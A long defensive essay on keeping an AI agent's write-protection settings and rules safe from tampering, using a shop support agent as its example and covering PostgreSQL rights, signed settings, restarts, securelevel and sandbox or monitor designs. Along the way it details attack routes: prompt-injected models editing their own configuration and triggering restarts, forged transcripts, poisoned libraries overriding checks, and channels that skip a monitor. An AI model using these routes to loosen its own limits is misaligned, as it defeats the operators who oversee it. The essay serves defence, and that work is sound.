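The support agent reads WRITE_MODE once, at startup, but it reads its rules at every call. If the contractor changes a rule at 14:00, the agent can delete a ticket at 14:01, and the contractor can restore the rule at 14:02. If the shop compares the rules with a saved copy every night, it will find no difference. A change to the stored WRITE_MODE does nothing until the next start, so an attacker who can't restart the agent has to wait, and anyone who checks the file in the meantime can see the wrong value.

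The same delay also slows the shop's response in an emergency. Suppose WRITE_MODE has a third value, "none", and the on-call engineer sees the agent closing the wrong tickets. If the engineer writes "none" in the file, the running agent will keep closing them until it restarts.

A developer can get the better half of each arrangement by having the agent read the setting both at start and at every call, and use whichever value is stricter:

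mode in force = the stricter of (value read at start, value stored now)

The engineer's "none" then works immediately, while a change to "all" has no effect on the running agent. The same idea works for the rules table if the agent keeps a copy of the permissions it loaded at start and allows only those still in the table. To take effect, the contractor's change at 14:00 would have to remain in place until a restart.

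Rereading the settings doesn't help if the software also reuses older decisions. pgEdge describes an example in the documentation for SafeSession, its PostgreSQL extension for making chosen accounts read-only. SafeSession checks for forbidden function calls when PostgreSQL analyses and plans a command. PostgreSQL can store that plan and run it again later, so a plan made before an administrator restricted the account would escape the check. SafeSession therefore discards a session's stored plans when the session becomes restricted. An agent that stores earlier approvals for speed needs to do something similar whenever its rules change.

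### What an environment variable protects

On Linux, a program receives its environment when it starts. According to the Linux man-pages' *environ(7)*, the environment is a list of strings, usually in the form "name=value", and a child process inherits a copy of its parent's. After that, the copies are independent. Editing the shop's settings file doesn't change the running agent's environment. Code inside the agent can change the agent's copy, but the file stays the same, and the process manager will give the original value to the next agent it starts.

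When the agent starts a program that reads its protection setting from the environment, the agent's process can control that setting. Suppose the agent launches a helper to deal with complaints, and the helper reads WRITE_MODE from its environment. A poisoned library in the agent's process could set the variable to "all" before the launch, and the helper would normally inherit that value. A parent process can also give its child an entirely new environment.

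An engineer who inspects a running agent's environment can also be misled. On Linux, `/proc/<pid>/environ` shows the environment the program had when it started, according to the Linux man-pages' *proc_pid_environ(5)*. The process may have changed its copy since then, and the write-protection check may be using a program variable that differs from both.

Despite these weaknesses, some tools accept a write permission only from the environment. *Read-only by default* explains the reasoning for ContextRelay, which runs two coding agents in one session and keeps its settings in a file inside the project. To let an idle agent edit files on its own, the operator has to enable this in the settings file and also set CONTEXTRELAY_WRITE_MODE_ENABLED in the shell that launches the program. A daily spending cap must come from the environment too. ContextRelay never reads the variable or the cap from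 a file, so a stranger's repository cannot switch on autonomous edits, even with the most permissive settings possible.

This helps against an attacker who can write the project's files but can't influence how the operator launches the program, such as a malicious contributor or an agent that can write only through a file-editing tool. It stops helping if the attacker can write a file that sets the environment variables. Many programs load variables from a file named .env in the project folder, and a user's shell runs a startup file that can set variables for everything launched afterwards. An agent with an unconfined shell doesn't need such a file, because it can launch a second copy of the program with any environment. ContextRelay acknowledges that it offers no protection against another process under the same operating-system user.

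The environment variable also protects only the feature that requires it. ContextRelay's general read-only switch is in the project's settings file, along with a list of permitted capabilities. By default, the list allows all eight capabilities, including writing files and running commands. "Read-only by default" refers to the autonomous edits and to read-only helper agents, so an operator who wants the two main agents to be read-only has to set that separately.

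### Settings files that the agent's account can write

If the agent's account can write the settings file, the protection depends on the check recognising every attempt to do so. Rampart, a program that tests agents' commands against a written policy, refuses file edits inside its settings folder. It also refuses commands whose text contains the names of its own policy-editing commands. According to Rampart's documentation, matching the text of commands catches all attempts to wrap a forbidden command inside another.

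That claim is too strong, because a program can change a file that isn't named in the command that starts it. *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk*, from NVIDIA's AI Red Team, calls checks on tool calls insufficient for much the same reason. The Rampart project also acknowledges that an agent running under the same account can edit the policy directly if Rampart crashes or is bypassed.

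Rampart addresses this by creating a second operating-system account that owns the policy files and runs the policy service. The agent's account can't read or write the files, and it contacts the service over a local network connection. Protecting the files then depends on file permissions, which the kernel enforces the same way for every program, instead of on recognising text.

NVIDIA's team wants the operating system to block every agent write to a configuration file, wherever the file is, with no option to approve exceptions. Users would have to edit the file by hand. The team warns that users may approve requests carelessly, as Anthropic found among Claude Code users, and that a malicious settings file in a shared repository can affect everyone who copies the repository.

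File permissions also have to cover the folder. On Linux and similar systems, an account that can write to a folder can usually delete a file there and put another in its place, even without permission to change the file itself. Joshi's rule is therefore that a sandbox must block creating, renaming or removing any off-limits path and the folders above it, even when the path doesn't exist yet. Joshi checked this rule in a real sandbox but labels it "Believed", a weaker grade than "Tested". There is better evidence that the file storing Joshi's "always allow" permissions is protected, because attempts to write to it from the file tools and from a sandboxed shell failed in every mode.

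Some programs merge several settings files, such as the user's and the project's. If the merge accepts every value, any contributor to the project can loosen the protection. One option Joshi lists is to accept looser values only from the user's own file. The project's file could still tighten the protection. The developer then has to know which fields loosen it, and some of Joshi's examples are easy to overlook, such as extra folders, the default mode and environment variables.

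### A read-only session and an account without write rights

"Read-only access" in PostgreSQL can mean two different things. It can be a setting on a session (the period between logging in and disconnecting) or an account without permission to write.

PostgreSQL's *SET TRANSACTION* describes the read-only setting for transactions, which are groups of database commands that take effect together. In a read-only transaction, PostgreSQL refuses commands that change rows in ordinary tables, create or remove tables, or grant rights. A session can make read-only the default for all its transactions, but it can also change that default back or override it for a single transaction. With a query tool, the model chooses the session's commands, so it can lift the restriction.

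A PostgreSQL user created an account with this default, expecting it to stop the account from changing anything. Lane (2014), a PostgreSQL developer, replied in *Creating a role with read only privileges* that a single command would undo the setting. Lane said it might prevent accidental changes but was "certainly no form of security restriction". In an earlier exchange, *Why READ ONLY transactions?*, Lane had refused to make it a security restriction, arguing that PostgreSQL's settings exist for convenient administration and were not designed to resist subversion.

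Account rights work differently. An account can update a table only if it has that right, and an account that lacks the right can't grant it to itself. PostgreSQL's *GRANT* lists several ways in which an account may have more rights than its administrator expects, though:

- The owner of a table has every right to it by default. Owners can take away their own right to update the table, but they can also give it back.
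- Superusers, PostgreSQL's administrators, bypass these rights altogether.
- An account can gain rights by belonging to a group, including the group that owns the table.
- Everyone shares the rights granted to PUBLIC, which includes accounts created later.
- If an account may update a whole table, revoking its right to update one column changes nothing.

A database account with limited rights can block writes that an agent's read-only mode fails to catch. Amazon Web Services publishes a program that gives agents access to PostgreSQL, and its read-only mode compared each query with a list of forbidden inputs. According to AWS's *CVE-2026-85787* (2026), the list was incomplete, so specially written database commands in the submitted content could change data. AWS fixed this in version 1.1.7. It also recommends connecting through an account that has only the rights it needs, and calls this "the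 strongest control", because the database then enforces the limit on every query it receives. Account rights also matter for Google's read-only query tool for agents, which runs commands with the rights of the logged-in database user, according to Google Cloud's *MCP Tools Reference*.

Many developers find separate accounts inconvenient. Arye (2025), in *Read-only connection mode for AI workflows*, asked PostgreSQL's developers for a connection that stays read-only whatever commands it receives. The proposal sensibly separates setting up the connection, which software usually does, from writing the commands, which the model may do. Peter Eisentraut objected that read-only mode is "a transaction property, not an access control system" and that if PostgreSQL's access control is insufficient, it should be improved. Jelte Fennema-Nio answered that there is no simple way to create a second account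 that has only an existing account's reading rights and stays up to date as those rights change.

Momjian (2026), in the same discussion, thought separate accounts were the right level of control but doubted that they are restrictive enough for an untrusted agent. An account without write rights may still be able to create temporary tables and call *security-definer functions*, which run with the rights of their owner. Suppose the shop's administrator has written such a function to update the rules table. PostgreSQL lets every account call a new function by default, so the agent could use it to change the rules despite having no right to update the table. The administrator should revoke that default right.

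Two products now offer a read-only session that the session can't undo. Google added one to its PostgreSQL service on 23 April 2026, according to Google Cloud's *Cloud SQL for PostgreSQL release notes*. Google Cloud's *Create Cloud SQL for PostgreSQL read-only sessions* says the setting can be "off", "on" or "locked". A session can switch between the first two, but "locked" lasts until the session disconnects. The software can set "locked" in its connection string, and the connection then fails if the server is too old to support it. This stops a model that controls only the queries from turning writes back on. A poisoned library with the database password could still open a second connection without the setting. A team worried about this can have an administrator lock the account instead, which Google also supports.

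SafeSession restricts a session if the account that originally logged in is on the server's list of restricted accounts. Only superusers can change that list, and the session can't escape the restrictions by switching to another role or calling a security-definer function. SafeSession has known gaps, however. For instance, it can miss functions that PostgreSQL calls directly to handle a custom data type. pgEdge describes the project as still under active development.

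### One database account or several

Suppose the shop started with a single database account that owns all its tables. The support agent, the contractor's reporting job and the administrator's page for editing rules all log in with it. The shop now creates three accounts, none of which owns a table:

- The *ticket account*, for the agent, can read orders and rules, add tickets, and change a ticket's status and note.
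- The *report account*, for the contractor, can read tickets and orders.
- The *rules account* can read and change the rules table. Only the administrator has its password.

| Attacker | With the shared account | With separate accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Customer, if the agent has only the ticket tool | can change tickets | can change tickets |
| Customer, if the agent has a query tool | can change tickets, and also orders and rules if the query gets past the check | can change only tickets |
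| Contractor | can change everything | can only read |
| Someone who edits the file with WRITE_MODE | after a new start, the agent may write everything | after a new start, the check allows everything, but the database still refuses all writes except to tickets |
| Author of a poisoned library in the agent | can change everything | can ignore the rules, but can change only tickets |
| Thief with the administrator's password | can change everything | can change the rules, but not tickets or orders |

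The separate accounts make no difference in the first row, because changing tickets is the agent's job. In most of the other rows, they help because the agent can do only what the rules table and the ticket account both permit, and different people control those two limits. If a thief uses the rules account to allow ticket deletion, the agent's check will accept a deletion, but the database will refuse it because the ticket account has no right to delete.

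To hold the poisoned library to the rules about tickets as well, the shop would have to move those rules into the database.

This creates some extra administration for the shop. The value "all" was there for the yearly stock count, which needs to write to tables the ticket account can't write to. The shop could run the count as a separate job with its own account. But if the shop put that account's password in the agent's settings file, the poisoned library could read the password and write to those tables too.

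### Can the agent detect a hostile value?

If the shop can't keep every attacker away from a data store, it can try to make the agent reject bad values from it. Suppose the attacker can write anything to the file that contains WRITE_MODE, but has no code running in the agent's process and can't change the agent's program files.

*A signed setting* carries a digital signature, a number computed from the setting and a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can verify the signature, but only someone with the private key can produce it. If the administrator keeps the private key on another machine, the attacker can write "all" in the file but can't sign it, and the agent refuses to start. This fails if the public key is in the same file, because the attacker can replace it with their own. It also fails if the scheme uses one secret key for both signing and verifying and the attacker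 can read the agent's copy. If the agent has a configuration tool that signs the changes it makes, a prompt-injected model could ask the tool for a signed "all".

Even a well-kept key doesn't stop the attacker from reusing an old setting. Suppose the administrator signs "all" on 14 December for the stock count and "tickets" on the 16th. In January, an attacker who saved a copy of the first file puts it back. Its signature is still valid, because the administrator really did sign it. This is a *replay* attack, and to prevent it the administrator has to sign more than the value:

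accept the setting only if the signature is valid, the setting names this agent, its version is at least the highest seen so far, and it hasn't expired

The agent's name prevents someone from copying a permissive setting signed for a test system to this agent. The version number prevents a return to December's file, provided the agent stores the highest version it has seen. If that number is kept only in memory, it is lost when the agent restarts, and if it is stored beside the setting, the attacker can lower it. An expiry date avoids the need to store a version number. The "all" setting of 14 December could expire the next morning, but the agent would then need an accurate clock, and the administrator would have to keep renewing the ordinary setting.

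If the administrator signs each row of the shop's rules table separately, an attacker can't alter a row but can still delete one. If the attacker deletes the row that prohibits deleting tickets, the agent can delete them whenever the check allows actions that no rule matches. To guard against this, the administrator can sign the whole table as a unit, or the developer can make the check refuse anything that no row allows.

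*A hash checked at start* is simpler. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file, and with a good hash function nobody can find a different file with the same fingerprint. The agent computes the hash of its settings file and compares it with the expected one. This also rules out replay, since the agent accepts only one version. But the expected hash must be stored somewhere the attacker can't write, such as the program's code. If it's in the code, the shop has to release a new version of the program whenever it changes a setting. The agent should also read the file only once and use the bytes it hashed, because the attacker can swap the file between two reads.

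A hash covers only the file itself. Joshi describes an unsolved problem in which the hash covers the settings for hooks (commands that run automatically at certain moments) but not the scripts they name, so someone can change a script and the hash still matches. The same would happen in the shop if the settings file named a profile whose values were in a second file.

*A read-only mount* lets the agent read a folder, but the kernel refuses all writes through the mount. It is a good defence against the agent itself, including a poisoned library inside it, as long as the agent lacks the administrator rights to undo the mount. It does not protect against an attacker who controls the storage behind the mount, which is usually on the host machine. If the attacker changes a file there, the agent reads the new version.

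*A built-in limit* is a constant in the agent's code that sets how loose the setting may be. The agent treats a looser, missing or unrecognised value as an error. If the limit is "tickets", an attacker who controls the settings file can write "all", but the agent will never use it. This needs no keys, clocks or version numbers, and an old value is as harmless as a new one. The limit is easy to program for WRITE_MODE because its values have an obvious order from "none" to "all". For the rules table, the code has to check that each permission is also on a built-in list, which is harder to get right if the rules contain conditions.

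The attacker can still choose any value within the limit. If the limit is "tickets" and an engineer sets the value to "none" in an emergency, an attacker who can write the file can change it back to "tickets" before the agent next starts. A signature with a version number would prevent that, so it works well alongside the limit. The attacker can also set the value to "none" when nobody wants it, or write nonsense so that the agent won't start. Either change leaves customers' tickets unanswered but the protection intact.

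## What if the attacker can restart the process?

A restart discards everything the agent's process held in memory, and the new process rebuilds its state from stored values. It sets the support agent's program variable to whatever WRITE_MODE the settings file now contains and reloads the checking function from the program files. A flag that recorded "already set" starts out unset. One-way restrictions end with the old process, so the launcher has to apply them again.

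A restart sometimes helps the defender, because it removes hostile code that has replaced the checking function in memory but changed nothing on disk. It can also undo the defender's work. Suppose the on-call engineer runs an emergency command that sets the program variable to "none" without saving it. If the agent then crashes, it restarts in "tickets" mode because nobody has changed the file.

When a coding agent resumes an earlier conversation, the new process trusts the transcript on disk as well as the stored settings. In the experiments in *Ring-0 by Default*, Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI all loaded a forged transcript record as a message from the user. An attacker who can write to the transcript can therefore give the agent instructions in the owner's name the next time someone resumes the session.

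### Four combinations

Developers may consider a setting safe because changing it requires a restart. To test this, suppose the support agent accepts whatever WRITE_MODE it finds in the file at startup.

| | Can't cause a restart | Can cause a restart |
|---|---|---|
| **Can't change the stored value** | A customer with an ordinary ticket: no effect | A customer whose attachment crashes the agent: it comes back with "tickets" |
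| **Can change the stored value** | A consultant with temporary access to the settings file: "all" takes effect at the next restart, whoever causes it | The on-call engineer: "all" takes effect within seconds |

Requiring a restart stops the customer who can crash the agent, because the file still contains "tickets". It only delays the consultant, and it gives no protection against the engineer, who can restart the process.

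An attacker who can choose the new process's settings belongs in the bottom right cell even without access to the file. For example, one who can launch the agent with WRITE_MODE set to "all" on the command line doesn't need to edit anything.

### Who can restart an agent

Few organisations keep a list of everyone who can restart a program, and the list is usually longer than they would expect.

| Who or what restarts the agent | When | Who else can make it happen |
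|---|---|---|
| Operator | on command | anyone who can persuade the operator that the agent is stuck |
| Process manager | after a crash or when the machine boots | anyone who can crash the agent or reboot the machine |
| Deployment pipeline, which builds and installs new versions | at each release | anyone whose changes it installs automatically |
| File watcher | when a watched file changes | anyone who can write to one of those files |
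| Container controller, which keeps a set number of copies running | when a copy fails a health check or its machine goes down | anyone who can overload the agent until it stops answering |

The second row almost always applies to an in-process attacker, because code in the agent's process can end the process and wait for the process manager to start a new one. A file watcher on the settings file is even riskier, because the same write changes the value and causes the restart, which merges two of the four combinations into one.

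Some agents can restart themselves. OpenClaw is an agent platform whose central program, the Gateway, holds the configuration. According to OpenClaw's *Config RPC (programmatic updates)*, the requests that change this configuration also accept a restart delay, and another request updates the software and restarts it. The source code of the agent's gateway tool, in a copy from OpenClaw (2026), imports a function that schedules a restart and contains a list of protected settings.

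That list had gaps because developers maintained it by hand and the configuration gained new fields faster than the list did, according to OSV's *GHSA-cwj3-vqpp-pmxr*. Before version 2026.4.20, a prompt-injected model with access to the tool could save changes to the sandbox policy and other settings, according to OSV's *GHSA-7jm2-g593-4qrc*. Such a model could probably also trigger the restart with the same tool.

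### A change that waits

Suppose the consultant writes "all" in the shop's settings file on 3 March, and the shop closes the consultant's account the next day. The running agent keeps using "tickets". On 24 March, a developer releases a new version of the date library, the pipeline restarts the agent, and the agent can now write to the whole database. An engineer who investigates will probably start with what changed on the 24th and find a harmless library update.

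Even rare restarts don't make the wait very long. If an agent restarts on one day in thirty, at random, the chance that a saved change has taken effect after 21 days is

1 − (29/30)²¹ ≈ 0.51.

An administrator can cause the same delay by accident. One of OpenClaw's requests confirms only that a change was written to the file, so a "saved" message doesn't mean the running program is using the new value. The administrator might test the agent, see no difference, and conclude that the change was harmless.

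In the Claude Code flaw involving a missing settings file, the planted commands likewise ran only when Claude Code next started. Criminals have also used startup settings in a real attack. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes Mini Shai-Hulud, malware that compromised about 323 npm packages in May 2026. The malware added a command to Claude Code's project settings that ran at the start of each session, and a task to the VS Code editor's settings that ran when someone opened the folder. Each run stole credentials again and looked for other repositories to infect. The malware spread as ordinary code and did not need to manipulate a model.

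Removing the source of such a change doesn't undo it. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026), which classifies attacks through skills (add-on packages of instructions and code), notes that the effects usually survive the removal of the skill that caused them. Restarting is therefore a poor first response to an agent that is behaving strangely. It clears the evidence in memory and may activate a setting that hadn't yet taken effect. It is safer to stop the agent, inspect its startup files and rebuild them from a trusted copy before restarting it.

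### What BSD learned about booting

The BSD operating systems addressed this problem with securelevel, a kernel setting that prevents even an administrator from making certain changes. *Re: modules and securelevel* (Cox, 1996), a message to a Linux mailing list, describes the method as "boot the machine so far, then close all the security doors until a reboot".

The manuals differ slightly on who can lower the security level. In NetBSD's *secmodel_securelevel* and OpenBSD's *securelevel*, only init can. In CheriBSD's *security*, a copy of the FreeBSD manual page, no process can. But according to FreeBSD's *Security*, administrators can easily lower it by changing two values in a startup file and rebooting.

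An attacker with an administrator's rights can do the same unless something protects that file. Protecting it isn't enough either, because the machine runs many other programs before it raises the level, and a hostile change to any of them could prevent the level from ever rising. NetBSD's rule is that nobody may be able to modify, after the level goes up, any program that runs before then or any file such a program reads. If B is the set of those programs and files, and W is the set of files an attacker can write while the protection is in force, the rule is

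B ∩ W = ∅,

which means that the two sets have nothing in common. NetBSD explicitly includes shell scripts and the kernel itself in B, and counts all of B as part of the trusted computing base.

B can be large. FreeBSD raises the securelevel quite late in startup, because some startup work is impossible afterwards. Its documentation warns that securelevel usually gives "a false sense of security". It also warns that protecting every file in B would make maintenance a nightmare, because an administrator would have to take the machine down to edit a configuration file.

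OpenBSD's developers made B smaller. According to a comment in a startup script from OpenBSD (2000), the level should not be kept in a configuration file, because an administrator then has to lock about five files instead of just the kernel and init. In July 2014, the developers removed the configurable value, which they guessed two people used, and made the startup script always raise the level. Administrators can still supply a script that runs before the level rises, so that script needs protection too.

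For the support agent, B contains the launcher, the settings file and the process manager's instructions for starting the launcher. The instructions are easy to forget, but anyone who can edit them can make the process manager start the agent without the launcher, and the new process will have no kernel restrictions. The launcher's Landlock policy prevents the agent from editing any of these files, but it doesn't restrict the consultant.

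### Settings read before the user trusts the folder

Coding agents have to decide at startup whether to trust settings that came with a project. Claude Code used to read these settings before asking whether the user trusted the folder. Anthropic received reports of three flaws of this kind between mid-2025 and January 2026, and in each case it made the program wait until the user had accepted the trust prompt before processing input from the folder.

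The published advisories show that more than the agent's own settings has to wait. GitLab's *CVE-2025-59536* (2025) concerns code in the project itself. In GitLab's *CVE-2025-65099*, Claude Code checked the version of Yarn, a JavaScript package manager, and Yarn could run code named in the project's own Yarn configuration before returning the number. Any helper program that starts inside the folder may also read files there.

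A setting can be dangerous even if it doesn't name a command. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* describes another Claude Code flaw, CVE-2026-21852, in which a project's configuration could change the address of the model's server and send all traffic, including login tokens, to an attacker. Anthropic now advises developers to treat opening a project and loading its configuration like a request arriving from the internet.

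Waiting for consent leaves a gap if the program records only that the user trusts a folder. A contributor can add a hostile setting a month later, and the program will load it at the next start without asking again. To close the gap, the program has to record which settings the user accepted and ask again when they change.

### Starting safely, and what it costs

The shop's launcher can check the settings before it applies the kernel's limits and starts the agent. The simplest policy is to start in the strictest mode, "none", and wait for an authorised person to allow more. An attacker who changes the file and crashes the agent then gains nothing. But if the agent crashes overnight, it can't update any tickets until someone approves it, and automating that approval would remove the protection. A reasonable compromise is to start in "tickets" and never store "all". For the yearly stock count,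 a person would have to grant "all" to the running process, and the permission would end when that process ends.

The launcher should also refuse to start the agent if WRITE_MODE is missing or has a value it doesn't recognise. OpenClaw does this for its whole configuration, so an unknown field or invalid value stops the Gateway from starting. However, a typo can then cause an outage, possibly weeks after someone made it. Validation also can't catch the consultant's change, because "all" is a valid value.

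To catch that, the launcher can compare the settings with the last approved version and stop if the new ones are looser. The approved copy must be stored where the attacker can't change it. The FreeBSD manual page recommends checking files from a separate machine with limited access, at least once a day and more often for configuration files. A daily check would have caught the consultant's change of 3 March long before the 24th, but it would miss a change followed by a crash ten minutes later. It therefore makes sense to also check at every start. With this check in place, someone has to approve even legitimate changes that loosen the settings before they can take effect.

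OpenClaw's configuration requests include a similar comparison, but its purpose is to keep two administrators from overwriting each other's work. Each request must contain a hash of the current file, and the Gateway rejects the request if the file has since changed. An attacker who can read the current configuration can supply the right hash, so a match doesn't show that anyone approved the change.

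A more ambitious check covers who wrote a file as well as what is in it. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) proposes a runtime that seals the most important startup files against changes and marks other files as tainted if an attacker may have influenced them. The runtime does not load a tainted file while the agent has access to high-risk tools. In the researchers' own tests on one agent framework, these and two further measures blocked every attack they had demonstrated. This approach would seriously restrict the support agent, which reads strangers' tickets all day. Any notes it saved for itself would count as tainted, so it couldn't load them at the next start without giving up its high-risk tools.

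The shop can also split restart rights and configuration rights, which the on-call engineer now holds together, between different people. If only the administrator could edit the settings file, a thief with the engineer's password could restart the agent but not loosen its write protection. The engineer still has to be able to tighten the protection at night, so the shop could provide a command that accepts only stricter values and saves them. Separating the rights doesn't stop a delayed change, because the engineer may restart the agent for an innocent reason and unknowingly apply a setting that an attacker changed earlier. It would help if the restart command first displayed the difference: "WRITE_MODE will change from tickets to all."

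Finally, the shop can record every loosening twice, when someone saves it and when a process starts using it, with the old value, the new value and the account responsible. If it had done so in March, the engineer could have used the second entry to go straight from the library update on the 24th to the consultant's edit on the 3rd. The records should go to another machine, since an attacker who can edit the settings file may be able to edit a log beside it. They are easy to keep, but they don't block anything, so they can prevent damage only if somebody reads them before the next restart.

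## What is gained by enforcing the limit outside the agent's process?

A check outside the agent's process keeps working after hostile code takes over that process, as long as the code lacks permission to write where the check runs. The shop's database server already provides such a check, since it blocks the ticket account from changing orders whatever happens inside the agent. A coding agent that edits files and runs commands usually has no such server, so its developers have to build a barrier themselves.

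A barrier only protects things on one side from things on the other. Suppose the shop puts the whole support agent in a container, along with the checking function and WRITE_MODE. The poisoned date library can no longer damage the rest of the machine, but it can still set WRITE_MODE to "all", because the setting is in the container too. To protect the setting from the library, the shop has to keep both the setting and the check outside. Even then, the on-call engineer can edit the settings file, because the engineer is also outside the container.

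### Four places for the check

A *container* is a group of processes that the kernel gives a separate view of files, processes and the network. A *virtual machine* has its own kernel, and a program called a *hypervisor* separates it from the rest of the computer. A *microVM* is a stripped-down virtual machine that starts quickly. In a *confidential virtual machine*, the processor also prevents the hypervisor from reading or changing the machine's memory.

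In each row of this table, the agent's code is on one side of the barrier and the check is on the other.

| Barrier | What it newly stops | What must still work correctly | Main costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate operating-system accounts | hostile code that tries to change the check's memory or files | the kernel, the file permissions, any service that both accounts can use | administrator rights at setup, permissions to maintain |
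| Container around the agent | the same code when it looks for other files, processes or local services on the machine | the kernel, the container software, whatever folders and connections the container receives | images to build and update, slower start |
| Virtual machine around the agent | hostile code that exploits a flaw in the kernel it runs on | the hypervisor, the host machine, the software that serves the virtual machine's files and network | more memory, a second operating system to maintain |
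| Two confidential virtual machines, one for the agent and one for the check | hostile code that has taken over the host, or a hostile host administrator | the processor, its firmware, everything in the check's machine | special hardware, slower file and network access |

OpenAI learned what a separate account adds while building a sandbox for Codex on Windows. Wiesen's *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows* describes a first version that ran commands under the user's own account. Windows checked each write against both the user's rights and an identity created for the sandbox. This limited writes to chosen folders and kept the project's .codex folder, which can hold Codex's own settings, read-only.

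The network limit was much weaker. Firewall rules need administrator rights, so the first version instead set environment variables that sent the traffic of common tools to a dead address. Wiesen calls this "advisory", because a program can ignore the variables and open a connection itself. Windows Firewall couldn't block only the sandboxed commands while they ran under the user's account. Codex now runs each command under one of two separate accounts, and the firewall blocks one of these accounts from the network.

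This design requires a setup step that needs an administrator, changed permissions on the user's folders, and two extra programs. The sandbox accounts can also read most of what the user can read, so the design protects files from changes much better than it protects secrets. Codex's agent loop still runs as the user, so a poisoned library in the loop would run outside the sandbox with the user's permissions.

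An agent in a container or a separate account still uses the host's kernel. *Tracekit Box* (2026) gives this as a reason to run each job in its own microVM, since one kernel bug affects every container on the machine. The container software gVisor reduces the risk by placing a second kernel, which runs as an ordinary program, between the container and the host's kernel. In a healthcare deployment described in *Caging the Agents* (2026), gVisor added about 2 to 5 milliseconds to each new network connection and slowed sequential file reads by 20 to 40%. Neither delay matters much when the model takes 500 to 3,000 milliseconds to reply.

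Published sources differ on whether containers or microVMs start faster. Wang and Zheng (2026), in *Sandlock*, list about 6 milliseconds for their own process sandbox, 100 for a Firecracker microVM, 200 for gVisor and 300 for a Docker container that runs without administrator rights. Wang works for the company that makes Sandlock. Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)*, report that microVMs start more slowly than containers on the platform where DeepSeek trains its agents. The order evidently depends on the set-up. Huang and colleagues also give a clearer measure of overhead, reporting that one of their machines can hold up to 3,200 containers or 800 microVMs.

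These drawbacks are small for a company that runs one support agent. For individuals, the inconvenience may matter more than the added milliseconds. *SideKernel* (2026) reports that most users of coding agents run no sandbox at all, although its evidence is anecdotal.

### Azure SRE Agent: handles instead of credentials

After Azure SRE Agent rebuilt its own login, Microsoft separated the agent loop from the code the model writes. The loop stays in a trusted runtime, while the tools and the model's code run in a microVM that accepts requests from the loop over a narrow interface. Inside the microVM, the agent can inspect files and start programs freely, but it can't reach the software that sets its policy or fetches its credentials.

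The tools still have to log in to other services. If the microVM held a password for GitHub, any hostile code there could use it, and blocking other websites wouldn't help because the agent needs GitHub for its work. Microsoft therefore gives the tools *handles*, which are strings that mean nothing outside one proxy. When the agent uploads a change to a code repository, the sequence is as follows:

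1. The loop sends the tool call to the microVM.
2. The program git starts there and asks for a credential in the usual way, but receives a handle.
3. Git sends its request, with the handle in it, to the proxy outside the microVM.
4. The proxy checks that the handle belongs to this tool call, this destination and this operation, and that nobody has used it before.
5. If so, the proxy replaces the handle with a short-lived credential and forwards the request.

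Hostile code that copies the handle gains very little, because the handle works for only one request to one repository. The proxy also renews expired credentials, so the agent no longer has a reason to reconstruct the login.

This description dates from August 2026, when Microsoft published *Stop restricting the agent. Start restricting its environment.* A June copy of Microsoft's product documentation instead describes a separate service that issues a short-lived token to the tool's process, although it also says tool code never handles tokens directly. If the process receives a real token, hostile code there could use it until it expires or the tool call ends, so the handles are the safer design.

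For the shop, this arrangement would solve the problem with the refund tool, because the model's Python code would run in the microVM while the checking function and WRITE_MODE stayed outside with the loop. The arrangement would not solve the problem with the date library if the loop loads that library, because the library would then be in the trusted runtime with the check. To fix that, the shop would have to move date parsing into the microVM too, or put the whole loop behind a barrier.

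Microsoft also limits the agent according to who is using it. A user with read-only access gets an environment without the tools for making changes, and the agent can't gain more access by using the memory or connections of a colleague with greater permissions. Without this rule, a junior employee could use the shared agent to do things they aren't allowed to do directly.

### Anthropic: who can grant an exception?

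A barrier is weaker if something on the other side can be talked into opening it. Anthropic's products differ on this point.

On claude.ai, the model's code runs in a gVisor container on Anthropic's servers, with a file system that lasts for one session. The code can't reach the user's computer, so there is little need for exceptions. Claude Code has to work on the user's files. Its sandbox allows writes inside the project folder and denies network access by default, and Anthropic says this reduced permission prompts by 84%. But a process outside the sandbox decides whether to sandbox each command, and a persuasive injected prompt or a careless click can lead it to run a command without the sandbox.

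Claude Cowork is Anthropic's desktop agent for general office work. Its users often can't judge whether a shell command is safe, so Anthropic wanted a limit that didn't depend on their approval. The original version put the entire agent, including its loop, in a virtual machine on the user's computer. The virtual machine could access only the host folders that Cowork shared with it, and the user's credentials stayed outside. No outer process could run a command outside the virtual machine, so neither the model nor a tired user could get one run there.

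Cowork can share a folder as read-only, writable, or writable without permission to delete. These modes still limit writes if the agent is compromised, provided the software that enforces them follows symbolic links before deciding whether a path is allowed.

In the original design, the agent loop ran inside the virtual machine, so if the machine failed to start, the agent failed too and couldn't help the user find the fault. Anthropic later moved the loop outside and left only code execution inside. It says this had minimal security impact, because the virtual machine still controls which files and network addresses that code can reach.

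That assessment is fair for code that the model writes. The change matters more for a poisoned library in the loop, because the library would now run directly on the user's computer. Anthropic also moved local tool servers out of the virtual machine and treats them like any other software that a user or administrator chooses to install. The later Cowork therefore resembles Azure SRE Agent, with a trusted loop and confined tools.

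### Kairos: every effect through a few channels

Kairos, the monitor by Hempel and colleagues, runs an unmodified agent in a microVM and treats the model, the loop, the tools and any scripts as one untrusted unit. A monitor on the host watches the microVM's three channels to the outside, which carry files in the working folder, network traffic and the conversation with the user. A file change reaches the monitor as the same file operation whether it came from a tool call or from a script the agent wrote.

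Hempel and colleagues claim three guarantees for this arrangement, which they call confinement:

- Every effect that leaves the microVM passes the monitor.
- No effect becomes irreversible until the monitor releases it.
- Nobody outside ever observes an effect that the monitor refused.

The guarantees hold even if the agent is entirely hostile, but only if no channel out of the microVM bypasses the monitor. If an administrator added a second shared folder or a direct network connection for convenience, an effect, such as a changed file or a sent request, could leave without passing the monitor. The host and the monitor also have to work correctly, and Kairos does not consider attackers who escape from the microVM.

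The guarantee about irreversible effects lets Kairos postpone difficult decisions. In the earlier example, an agent follows an outsider's guide and writes a script that runs whenever someone records a change. Kairos puts the script in a temporary copy of the working folder and lets the agent continue. When the agent records its change, the script runs and tries to send out a private key, but the monitor blocks the request. A separate language model, which judges cases the written policy can't decide, then discards the script based on this evidence, leaving the real folder unchanged.

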